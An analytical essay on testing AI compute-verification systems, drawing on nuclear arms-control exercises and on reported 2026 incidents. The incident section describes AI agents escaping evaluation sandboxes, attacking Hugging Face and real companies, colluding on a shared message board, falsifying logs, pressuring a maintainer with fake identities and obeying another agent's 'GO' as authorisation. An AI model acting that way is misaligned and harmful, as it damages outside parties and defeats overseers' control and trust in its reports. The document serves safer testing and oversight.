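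A contest in which the same teams build the checks, work under them and try to defeat them would test far more than a contest against a fixed detector. It would also need more real hardware than any contest in this field has had. The Institute for Progress estimates that one advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and that an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions, and it hopes companies will donate equipment. It says Lucid Computing and others are developing the idea.

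The proposed prizes don't reward any team for keeping its agreement. If every team is known to be cheating, an accusation needs little evidence and the contest can't measure false alarms. The requirement for proof partly addresses this. The organisers could also secretly instruct some teams to comply, pay them as much as a successful cheat would earn, and fine anyone who wrongly accused them.

Longview Philanthropy planned to distribute between $2 million and $10 million for research on hardware-enabled mechanisms, the features and devices that let chips verify or enforce rules about their own use. The call covers sensors that distinguish training from inference by power use or other physical signals. Longview also asked for "builder-breaker competitions", in which defenders build devices that limit how fast data can leave a server and attackers try to get round them. These devices are a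 good target for a contest because judges can measure how much data got out, whereas success at hiding a training run is much harder to score.

The call also offers money for attacks on existing security features in AI chips and on newly developed devices. The ideal applicant would be an experienced hardware security team that carries out its own attacks and holds several competitions over time. This combines a grant for specialists with prizes for outsiders, so the specialists would still provide some testing if a competition attracted nobody capable.

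Longview Philanthropy requires attackers to work closely with the people who build the devices. Close contact saves time and gives attackers the knowledge they need for white-box tests, but it can also lead them to share the builders' assumptions. Under the plan for the European testbed, by contrast, Lucid cannot review the tests in advance. A funder could get some of the benefits of both approaches by having the builders hand over full documentation at the start and then letting the red team choose its attacks.

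## Arms control exercises with staged cheating

Contests mostly test equipment, while arms control exercises also test inspectors, who work on a host's premises and must decide what to believe. Nuclear inspectors, like verifiers in an AI data centre, need to look closely enough to catch cheating without learning the host's secrets. In 1967 the United States used real nuclear weapons and deliberate fakes to measure how well inspectors detected cheating and how much secret information they learned.

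### Field Test 34

The US Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency set up Project Cloud Gap in 1963 to test possible disarmament measures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*. The project ended with Field Test 34, which concerned an American offer to transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union transferred 40,000. Each country would obtain the uranium by destroying nuclear weapons under inspection. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes how American officials rehearsed the inspected destruction at four American weapons plants.

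The organisers mixed 40 real weapons with 32 fakes and divided them into four identical batches of 18. The 26 inspectors, nearly all serving officers who knew about nuclear weapons or chemistry, trained for ten days and worked in teams of two or four. They did not watch the dismantling itself. They examined the weapons beforehand and then followed the materials from plant to plant, with one of four levels of access to the weapons:

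- *Level 1:* the outside of the weapon, its weight and its dimensions.
- *Level 2:* also a look through open access doors, and a Geiger counter.
- *Level 3:* also photographs, and instruments that indicate which radioactive materials are inside.
- *Level 4:* also X-ray images.

All four types of fake contained some real nuclear material. The organisers expected inspectors to detect one type at level 2, a second at level 3 and a third at level 4, but they expected the fourth to pass at every level. Inspectors had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for doubting it.

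| Access | Fakes called fake | Real weapons called fake | Classified items exposed | Estimate for a purpose-built plant | Relative value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 3% | 15% | 34 | 1 | 9 |
| Level 2 | 40% | 10% | 41 | 3 | 18 |
| Level 3 | 53% | 8% | 60 | 5 | 27 |
| Level 4 | 62% | 5% | 112 | 59 | 97 |
| Full access (on paper only) | 100% | 0% | not counted | not counted | 445 |

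The last column shows the average score that anonymous weapons experts gave for how useful the information would be to a foreign country. The bottom row comes from a later exercise in which five teams from weapons laboratories judged the same items from written descriptions.

At level 1, these rates give about 1.5 false accusations and 0.24 correct ones per batch of ten real weapons and eight fakes, so about six accusations in seven were wrong. The teams were right 48% of the time, but would have been right 56% of the time if they had called every item real. At level 4, about nine accusations in ten were correct, but no team identified all 18 items in a batch. Expertise did not make up for missing access, since the laboratory specialists caught only 8% of fakes on paper at level 1 and 58% at level 4.

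The detection rates depend heavily on which fakes the organisers built. If every fake had failed at the level the organisers expected, inspectors would have caught none at level 1 and 25%, 50% and 75% at the next three levels. The measured rates roughly follow that pattern. A real host would have used only the type designed to pass every level, and the 62% rate is weak evidence of how often inspectors would have caught that type.

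### The price of access

The count of exposed items overstates how much more the inspectors learned with greater access, because it includes some items more than once if several operations revealed them. The number of distinct items rose from 33 at the lowest access to 60 at the highest, and most of the increase came from the X-rays. Inspectors noticed only 56% of the classified information in front of them, which the agency attributed to their limited skill. A foreign government would presumably send more observant inspectors.

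Some of the leaks were unrelated to checking the weapons. Inspectors worked out the dimensions of a weapon component from empty, unclassified shipping containers. One team picked up a tiny sample of material in a work area that staff had already cleaned, and analysis revealed a secret. The agency estimated that a purpose-built plant with standard tools, masked surfaces and thorough cleaning would prevent nearly all such leaks. Such a plant would not stop the X-rays from revealing secrets, because the image that distinguishes a real weapon from a fake also shows how the weapon works.

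The agency also combined the field and paper results into an overall share of correct calls, which was 53%, 67%, 71% and 80% at the four levels and 100% with full access. These figures give a rough price for each extra percentage point:

price = increase in value of information exposed ÷ increase in correct calls

The burden on the host for added certainty is about 0.7 for the step from level 1 to level 2, then 2.3, 7.8 and 17.4 for the step to full access. The values are opinions, and a few experts scored full access extremely high, so the exact figures mean little. But the rise is steep enough to suggest that the last part of a verifier's certainty places by far the greatest burden on the host.

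Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, doubted the value of the whole test. The agency's internal memo *Project Cloud Gap* (1967) notes that X-rays revealed a great deal of design information without assuring inspectors that the weapons were real. It adds that the US government had decided it did not matter whether the destroyed weapons were real, as long as the agreed uranium and plutonium left military use. Inspectors would then not need to look inside a weapon, but the agreement would depend on measuring the material correctly.

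### Cheating in the host's laboratory

The inspectors were much worse at checking the material than at checking the weapons. They measured samples of uranium and plutonium in the plants' own laboratories, where staff secretly altered instruments or swapped materials in 187 of 504 sample operations. Inspectors caught seven of these, or 4%. They caught three of the seven because doctored equipment malfunctioned, and another because a technician made a careless remark. The last team, made up of three professional scientists, caught none of 12.

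A 4% risk of detection on each sample could still deter a host that had to cheat many times. But as the test went on, the organisers repaired the faulty equipment and briefed the technicians better, and the cheating became harder to detect. A state could make the same improvements in a rehearsal before any inspector arrived, much as Cankaya expects an operator to practise on a replica of a verification system.

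Laboratory specialists thought a host could make the uranium-235 content of a sample look up to 5% higher than it was. On a declared 60,000 kilograms, a 5% overstatement would hide a shortfall of about 2,900 kilograms. The agency concluded that inspectors need complete control of the laboratory. The same argument supports measuring electrical current with a probe the verifier owns instead of using readings reported by the operator's chips.

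Inspectors also tried to check that everything leaving the process weighed as much as what went in. The largest discrepancy was 800 pounds, which was only 3% of the batch's weight but equal to 93% of the weight of the nuclear material recovered from it. Similarly, a small percentage error in an account of a data centre's total computation can be large compared with the computation that inspectors care about.

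### Inspections with no cheat

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the United Kingdom, as a nuclear-weapon state, from helping Norway acquire nuclear weapons. When the two countries began studying how to verify warhead dismantlement in 2007, they therefore needed exercises that revealed nothing about real warheads. The UK-Norway Initiative (2012) lists three, held in 2008, 2009 and 2010. All three concerned managed access, the procedures by which a host lets outsiders into a sensitive site while controlling what they see.

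In the first two exercises, the countries swapped roles. Norwegians played the nuclear-armed state of Torland, and the British played inspectors from Luvania. In 2009 Torland dismantled a mock bomb containing radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, while the inspectors tried to keep track of the radioactive part throughout. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes the host's precautions. Torland took away phones and watches, supplied numbered notepads, covered sensitive objects and had its own staff take the measurements.

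The inspectors relied on an information barrier, a radiation detector whose electronics show only a green or a red light. Green means the container holds the declared type of radioactive material. The device then deletes the data. It gave the expected result all four times. The inspectors also marked seals with glitter, which forms a random pattern that is hard to copy, and compared photographs of the pattern to see whether anyone had replaced a seal.

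Other parts of the exercise went less well. Some seals peeled off painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. Covered objects could have concealed material. At times there were too few hosts to watch all the inspectors, so some could have taken measurements unsupervised. Even so, both teams said they were highly confident they had met their obligations.

Their confidence is weak evidence that the checks worked, because there was no staged cheating to catch. The participants realised afterwards that the host could have diverted material or fooled a measurement at several points. Field Test 34 shows how misleading an exercise without fakes can be. At level 1, its inspectors accepted 85% of the real weapons, so they would have looked competent if every weapon had been real, but the test with fakes revealed that they accepted almost anything.

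In 2010 the British hosted the exercise at their Atomic Weapons Establishment and the Norwegians inspected. The organisers told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the storage container was made. The inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the site, could not identify possible routes for diverting material, and failed to develop a suitable inspection strategy.

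Verification was again weaker when there was more secrecy, although the task, the site and the teams had all changed since 2009. The hosts had no violation to hide, but hosts who were cheating could have behaved the same way. Refusing access is therefore poor evidence of cheating unless both sides have agreed beforehand what the host must show. Norway and the United Kingdom drew a similar lesson and recommended agreeing on detailed procedures well before any visit.

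The two countries also noticed that hosts and inspectors became friendlier as the work progressed. An inspector who likes the host may mistake trust, which is a belief about the other side's motives, for confidence, which rests on evidence. The two countries have since run exercises for students with King's College London to study the difference.

### Proving that the reference is real

A green light showed that the container held the declared material, but nothing in the 2009 exercise could show that the material came from the declared type of bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialization problem. Seals and cameras can establish that the object leaving a building is the one that entered it. If the host brought in a fake, they establish only that the inspectors saw the same fake throughout. In symbols:

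P(real weapon dismantled) = P(first item is real) × P(chain of custody holds)

For example, inspectors who are 95% sure of the seals but only 60% sure of the original item can be 57% sure of the result. Perfect seals would raise that to just 60%.

Inspectors could compare each item with a reference measurement from a weapon known to be real. But they would first need to authenticate that weapon, and the host cannot open it for them without revealing its design. Even full access may not give inspectors certainty. In the paper exercise, specialists with complete information identified every item correctly, but some were only 99% sure that the real weapons would work as designed. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission thought only firing the weapons could make them certain, and they ruled that out.

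Records of a weapon's history can help if they agree with measurements. At a workshop in 2011, delegates suggested that inspectors would gain more confidence if verification covered more of a weapon's life than just its dismantlement. The measuring equipment also needs authenticating. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes an exercise in 2010 and 2011 in which American and British teams, playing two fictional nuclear powers, negotiated over the measuring equipment before they used it.

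A verifier of AI computing has a similar problem if an operator secretly trains a model while the verifier makes its reference recordings. Unlike nuclear inspectors, however, the verifier can remedy this by making the recordings on its own chips if the operator hands over the program, because a copy does the same work as the original.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have settled some doubtful cases, but they would also have given each side a chance to spy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than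 technical calculations. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

A calculation could have shown how likely inspectors were to find a secret test, but not whether that likelihood was high enough. Suppose a country has 100 doubtful tremors a year, one of which is a secret test. If inspectors choose sites at random, three inspections give a 3% chance of finding the test and seven give a 7% chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Whether 7%, or any other figure, is enough depends on how much the country would gain from one secret test and how much it would lose if caught, which seismology cannot determine.

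AMC Insights (2026) finds that arms control verification often becomes more intensive as weapons become more dangerous, but the relationship is only partial. One would expect this if negotiators as well as engineers set the standard for verification.

Daley accepts that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, but adds that politicians can exploit whatever uncertainty remains. A state could muffle an underground nuclear test by exploding the device in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that made cheating easier, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the other signs. The same argument could arise over computing. Kimpson and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the work that could be hidden from a power meter, and it is nearly three times what their best schedule hid. Opponents of an agreement would accurately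 quote the upper limit, and supporters would just as accurately quote the lower figure.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, provides for on-site inspections. In 2014, its preparatory organisation held a large field exercise in Jordan, in which inspectors searched a fictional country for signs of a simulated underground explosion. An exercise on that scale can show whether a team can move its equipment, search a wide area and negotiate access with its hosts, but a single inspection is not enough to estimate a detection rate.

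### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley's main claim is that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. A state that fears spying restricts the data it hands over, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Better analysis restores some of the rival's ability to detect cheating, but it also extracts more secrets from the same data, so the state restricts access further. Domestic critics then cite the remaining doubt to demand a higher standard of verification, which requires more intrusive monitoring. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) had already argued that small satellites and AI can improve monitoring without making arms control easier.

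Several results support individual steps in this chain. In Field Test 34, each increase in access improved detection and exposed more secrets. The information barrier protected the warhead's design, but its single coloured light gave inspectors little way to check the barrier itself, so the two countries had to design it jointly. In AI verification, better tools for analysing stored recordings could reveal secrets as well as old cheating. Improvements can also conflict when no spying is involved. In Kimpson's test, the hardened detector flagged honest work.

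Other results suggest that operators' secrets may be protected with little loss to inspectors. The agency's purpose-built plant would have reduced the exposed items at level 3 from 60 to 5 while leaving inspectors with the same instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe also lost little accuracy at a much lower sampling rate, which would protect the operator if slower recordings contain fewer secrets.

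The difference is whether evidence of compliance can be separated from the secret. Shipping containers revealed secrets but didn't help inspectors catch fakes, so the host could remove them without weakening the inspection. An X-ray both revealed secrets and helped catch fakes. Daley calls this separability "filterability" and wants the inspected state to be able to confirm what a monitor has collected, kept and passed on. Daley says it is conjecture whether that is possible for large AI clusters when the adversary is a state.

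So the modest version of the claim, that one improvement can worsen another, holds. No exercise has tested the full loop, in which each round leads to more restrictions and then more demands. The evidence for the loop's political steps is historical, mainly from the test-ban talks, and a laboratory could not reproduce those steps.

Daley also proposes "red-team doubt" as a way to slow the loop. Both sides would agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test, disclose who pays for the tests, have independent groups repeat them, and publish the uncertainty in the results. A trusted panel could keep the most sensitive methods secret. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the test-ban treaty's verification system. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with separate national exercises.

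### Where the comparison with computing breaks down

Nuclear inspectors look for materials with fixed physical properties. Plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a host can shield or replace the plutonium but cannot change those energies. Missile inspectors could also rely on physical measurement. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives the example of two Soviet missiles that had an identical first stage, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of the missiles. AI training has no agreed physical signature. Detectors recognise patterns that depend partly on software, which an operator can rewrite.

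Software also changes much faster than warheads. A measurement of one warhead can serve as a reference for others of the same type for as long as they exist, but an operator can change its AI software overnight and make a reference recording obsolete. Inspection procedures are slow to change by comparison. Norway and the United Kingdom expect that domestic regulators would need considerable time to approve changes to working practices at a nuclear site. The limit in an AI agreement can also go out of date, both because algorithms improve and because, as Daley notes, extra computation during inference can add abilities without a new training run.

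The hardest difference to engineer around is that AI chips have many lawful uses, so finding a GPU in use does not reveal a violation the way finding an undeclared warhead would. Daley compares data centres with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, though large clusters are easier to see. In Field Test 34, the organisers set aside work areas and hung curtains to hide everything else. But a data centre may run permitted and prohibited work on the same chips, along with the private work of companies that have no part in the dispute.

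Flags are also less reliable when most use is lawful. Fakes made up 44% of the items in Field Test 34, which is partly why most accusations at level 4 were correct. If covert training took up only 1% of chip-hours and the error rates stayed the same, about one flag in nine would be correct.

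## Running these exercises safely

The inspectors in Field Test 34 worked for the government whose secrets they learned, so the leaks did little harm. A test on a working AI cluster is harder to contain because outsiders are allowed to attack machines that hold valuable models and other people's data, and some of the attackers may be AI agents that act faster than people can follow. In 2026, agents in several cybersecurity tests attacked real systems whose owners had no part in the tests. Those tests did not concern compute verification, but a verification testbed that uses agents would face the same risks.

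### The 2026 evaluation incidents

The largest incident began at OpenAI in July, when the company was measuring how well its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. They ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have, so that the results would show their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around the isolation, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

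METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check whether they had reached the answer in the intended way. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

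OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' online search for solutions. METR's explanation better fits the fact that most of the agents already had the answers, though its investigators relied on AI programs they call "often-unreliable" to read most of the transcripts.

OpenAI lists four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. It also blames its own setup, because the monitoring it used elsewhere did not cover these tests and a software service shared by all the sandboxes had unknown flaws. Impossible tasks were a major factor. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had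 solved.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure and eventually found four incidents, all in test environments built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic reports that in one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

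In July, Anthropic described the incidents it had found by then as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection made the harm possible but does not explain why the model kept going.

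Another incident occurred in a test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Organisers who use agents can therefore reduce the danger considerably by choosing a different model.

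### Isolation, scoring and monitoring

AI agents could still be very useful for testing verification systems. An agent can try many variations on a disguise overnight and attack the system again after every software update, which few organisers could afford to pay people to do. OpenAI and Anthropic both use their own models to look for weaknesses in their sandboxes.

Isolation has to withstand very many attempts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. If each of 20,000 runs had a one in 10,000 chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape would be about 86%. An agent that escapes can also help the others if they share any service. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside testers. By default, the sandbox should connect only to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have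 the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI now puts high-risk work behind two separate layers of network isolation.

Every machine in a verification testbed reports to shared equipment, such as the node that compares the evidence in Lucid Computing's design, and attacking that equipment is part of the test. The organisers should give the red team a separate copy of this equipment with no route to a real verifier. Each agent also needs its own copy of any supporting software. Otherwise agents can share information through it, and a thousand failed attempts may include only a few independent ones.

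Scoring is more difficult because nobody knows beforehand whether the tasks in a verification test can be solved. Anthropic asks testers to confirm that every task has a solution, because agents often go out of bounds when it doesn't. If the detector is sound, every attack task is impossible, and OpenAI's agents caused the most trouble on impossible tasks. The organisers should give credit for an honest report that no attack worked. To find out whether an agent simply gave up, they can mix in versions of the detector with known weaknesses. If an agent finds 18 of 20 known weaknesses, its failure against the real detector is much better evidence that the detector is sound than if it had found only four.

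Organisers should also tell agents exactly how the scoring works, keep only the answer keys secret, and run the scorer where agents can't reach it. They also need a log made outside the agent's environment, because some OpenAI agents tried to alter the records of their own actions. METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, whereas OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records.

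Careful task wording also helps. Anthropic wants every prompt to list the permitted targets and actions, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims that may turn out to be false. Fictional targets should have names that cannot belong to anyone, such as addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing. OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software in its customer version could cut the rate at which agents attacked infrastructure more than 100-fold. It measured this with a test it built after the incident, so the effect may be smaller in a new situation.

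Monitoring has to happen during the run, because searching transcripts afterwards is slow and unreliable. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed one incident from January, which it found only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, chosen more widely, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look. Anthropic's new live monitor blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

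OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But it improved that monitoring using what it had learned from the same breach, so this is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different attack. Anthropic reports that its new monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor should therefore check actions and network traffic without relying on the model's explanation of them.

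### Stopping rules

OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents two weeks before the breach. It reports that a security tool detected unusual scanning inside the research network on June 27. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using a shared service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The service failed on July 4. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

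Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Checking alerts takes staff time. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of 20,000 runs produces 200 false alerts, which take 100 hours to review at half an hour each. Tired reviewers may start dismissing alerts. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives.

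Before an exercise starts, the organisers should write down the conditions for stopping it. These could include any contact with a system outside the agreed list, access to a real customer's data, a gap in the monitoring, slower service for customers, or training beyond an agreed limit. The person who can stop the exercise should not depend on it for a publication or a payment, and someone else should approve a restart. The stop also has to work when attackers control the cluster's software, so it should include a physical way to cut the network connection.

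If the organisers end an attack because it threatens customers, they should report it as an unfinished attempt rather than a detection, because they have not learned whether the verification system would have caught it.

### Authorisation and legal protection

Laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act make it a crime to access a computer without permission. A host can give permission for its own machines but not for those of its customers, its network provider or the makers of its software. Testers therefore need written authorisation from every owner whose systems are in scope, listing the machines, dates and permitted techniques. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the US act. That policy does not bind other countries or prevent private companies from suing. The host should therefore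 promise not to sue testers who follow the rules, and agree in advance who pays for accidental damage.

The staff who play the cheats also need protection, because they will sign false declarations and may forge readings. Before the exercise, the organisers can give a neutral party a sealed plan listing which chips will train covertly and when. The plan would prove that the organisers had ordered the deception. It would also provide the correct answers for scoring, so nobody could later reclassify a missed training run as permitted work.

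Agents need a way to check that permission is real. According to OpenAI, one agent hesitated during the attack on Hugging Face because its next step seemed unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Organisers should grant permission only through a channel that no agent can write to.

### Real training without a dangerous model

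A test of covert training needs something to detect, but it doesn't have to produce a useful model. The table lists four ways to run such a test without producing one.

| What the red team trains | What it allows testers to measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A model whose weight updates the chips discard | Whether sensors notice the training | Cannot show whether a disguise preserves learning |
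| A small open model on harmless public text | Detection and loss of learning | May not represent large runs |
| A small model learning by trial and error | Detection of training mixed with inference | Faulty scoring can teach cheating |
| A model a company had already planned to train | Detection at full scale | The company must reveal its schedule to the organisers |

Training runs that discard their updates are the safest choice for testing sensors outside the chip, since both the current probe and the simulated site meter detected such runs. But to score attacks by how much useful training they hide, the organisers have to let a model learn.

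Organisers can limit the risk by capping the computation. Sixteen H100 chips, each running for 30 days at 40% of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would complete about 1.7 × 10²² operations, roughly one six-thousandth of the reporting threshold in the rescinded US order. But a cap is not enough, because a short training run can remove the safeguards from a capable open model or give it a dangerous specialised capability. The organisers should therefore choose the starting model and the data themselves, and delete the weights after measuring them.

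Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) needs particular care. Anthropic deliberately trained a capable model in 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model then attacked outside systems and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. A model can therefore become dangerous even if nobody tries to teach it anything dangerous. An exercise that imitates this kind of training should use a small model with no access to outside tools.

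The last option in the table creates no additional model. A company already planning to train a model would tell the organisers about the run, but for part of it would declare to the verifier's team that the chips were doing inference. This is probably the only practical way to test verification on thousands of chips, although the company would have to trust the organisers with commercially sensitive plans.

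### Customers' data and model weights

Attacks on a live cluster could expose customers' data or interrupt their work. Organisers can avoid much of this risk by measuring detection and false alarms separately. To measure false alarms, they need only record customers' work while nobody is attacking. The red team can test detection by attacking a separate part of the cluster that processes artificial requests. This arrangement can't test attacks hidden among real customers' requests, so a later stage would need a few customers who have agreed to take part.

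Testers can show that an attack could steal secrets without using real ones. The organisers can plant fake model weights and invented customer records, each with a hidden marker, and award points for retrieving them. If a marker turns up outside the cluster, the organisers know something has leaked. They should also plant some of these fakes where only the verifier's equipment can reach them, because the host needs to know whether that equipment could be used for spying. The real weights and records should stay on machines the red team can't reach, much as hosts of nuclear inspections cover whatever inspectors don't need to see.

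A sensible starting point for the host is to follow Anthropic's security work, which reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to weights or customer data and set clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. A testbed that lets attackers try hidden network routes would still need to block outgoing traffic by default at its outer boundary, beyond the routes under test.

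### What attackers should know about the detector

A red team that knows nothing about a detector has to guess at the detector's weaknesses, so its failures may only show that it guessed badly. Against a classifier of chip telemetry, the best attack that used the classifier's internals evaded detection 94% of the time. A verifier that had tested its detector only against uninformed attackers would learn about such a weakness after the detector leaked, if at all.

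Suppose a detector catches 95% of covert training when its details are secret and 45% once the operator has a copy. If the chance of a leak is q, the average detection rate is

average = (1 − q) × 95% + q × 45%

With a 30% chance of a leak, this gives 80%. Even that is too optimistic, because an operator with a stolen copy knows it has one and is more likely to cheat. If operators cheat only when they have a copy, the relevant rate is 45%.

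A leak can also affect many sites if they share a classifier, and the verifier may not find out about it. Training a different classifier for each site would limit the damage but would require recordings from each one. Secrets that are easy to replace, such as the times of random checks, are safer to rely on, because replacing a compromised classifier may take weeks of new recordings and another round of tests.

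Testers are one possible source of leaks. In a security update, METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March. In May, attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. A red team with instructions for defeating a treaty's detector would attract much more capable thieves. METR's (2026) account of how it protects confidential information describes security tests and audits at least once a year and periodic reviews of who has access. For a detector that states want to steal, it would also be wise to keep the complete copy on the organisers' machines and have the red team work there.

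To measure how much a detector depends on secrecy, organisers could use three groups of attackers: one with no information, one with a published description of the method, and one with a complete copy of the detector that it can query without limit. Using three groups requires more testers and hardware time than using one. If the budget allows only one group, it should have the complete copy, because its results are the safest basis for deciding whether to rely on the detector.

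### Publishing a successful attack

When a red team finds a disguise that works, publishing it lets other researchers repair their detectors and test the repairs. Publication also gives rival states a reason to believe the reported results, and lets verifiers search stored recordings for earlier uses of the disguise. However, it also gives a future cheat a method that someone else has already developed and tested.

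Coordinated disclosure is a common compromise in computer security. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows a fixed time for repairs, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, normally gives makers 90 days. OpenAI took the first of these steps when it reported a flaw in its package service to the maker, JFrog, on July 6, one day after finding the damage.

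Coordinated disclosure works less well for methods of disguising a workload than for software flaws. There may be no single maker to notify, and the repair could require new sensors on thousands of machines. A retrained detector also needs new tests for false alarms before it counts as repaired. A 90-day deadline might suit a classifier, but a flaw in a chip could take years to remove.

But a verifier that can delay publication indefinitely can also go on claiming that a broken system works. Secrecy also becomes less useful over time, because others may find the same disguise. If a cheat has a 5% chance of discovering it independently each month, the chance that it has been discovered is 14% after three months and 71% after two years. An outside body should therefore hold the full report and set a publication deadline, which the verifier can extend only by showing progress on a repair.

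The organisers can release information in stages. They can immediately announce the general class of disguise, the version of the detector it defeated and how often it succeeded. They could then release recordings of disguised training so that others can improve their detectors. The program that produced the disguise would help a cheat most, so it should come last or go only to approved researchers. Rahman and Tajdari skipped these stages when they released the code for their disguises.

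Companies sometimes restrict publication for reasons unrelated to safety. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim quotations in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. By contrast, Anthropic released the whole transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could build on its analysis. A report on a verification test should say whether any omission protects the public or a company's business.

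### Who pays, who chooses and who can block publication

A host that pays the testers, selects their attacks and edits their report can get a favorable result without anyone lying. Lucid Computing addresses the selection of attacks by letting the host institute write the test plan, but control over the testers' pay and the report matters as much.

A tester can depend on a company for access even if it doesn't depend on it for money. METR took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days on site. OpenAI set the period they could examine, excluded its own response from the investigation, and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that it lost nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the report. But it also admits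 that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its decisions about drafting and redaction.

A verification agreement should state the number of days, the equipment and the documents that testers will receive. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get little time or information, which can make their results less rigorous. They note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

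Anthropic agreed to stronger terms in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors and may publish without approval. Anthropic can still remove a few kinds of information, including customer data and some details of model architecture. METR can say publicly if it considers the cuts excessive, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. These terms apply only to the top level of a three-level system. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that evaluators at the lowest level need the company's permission to publish.

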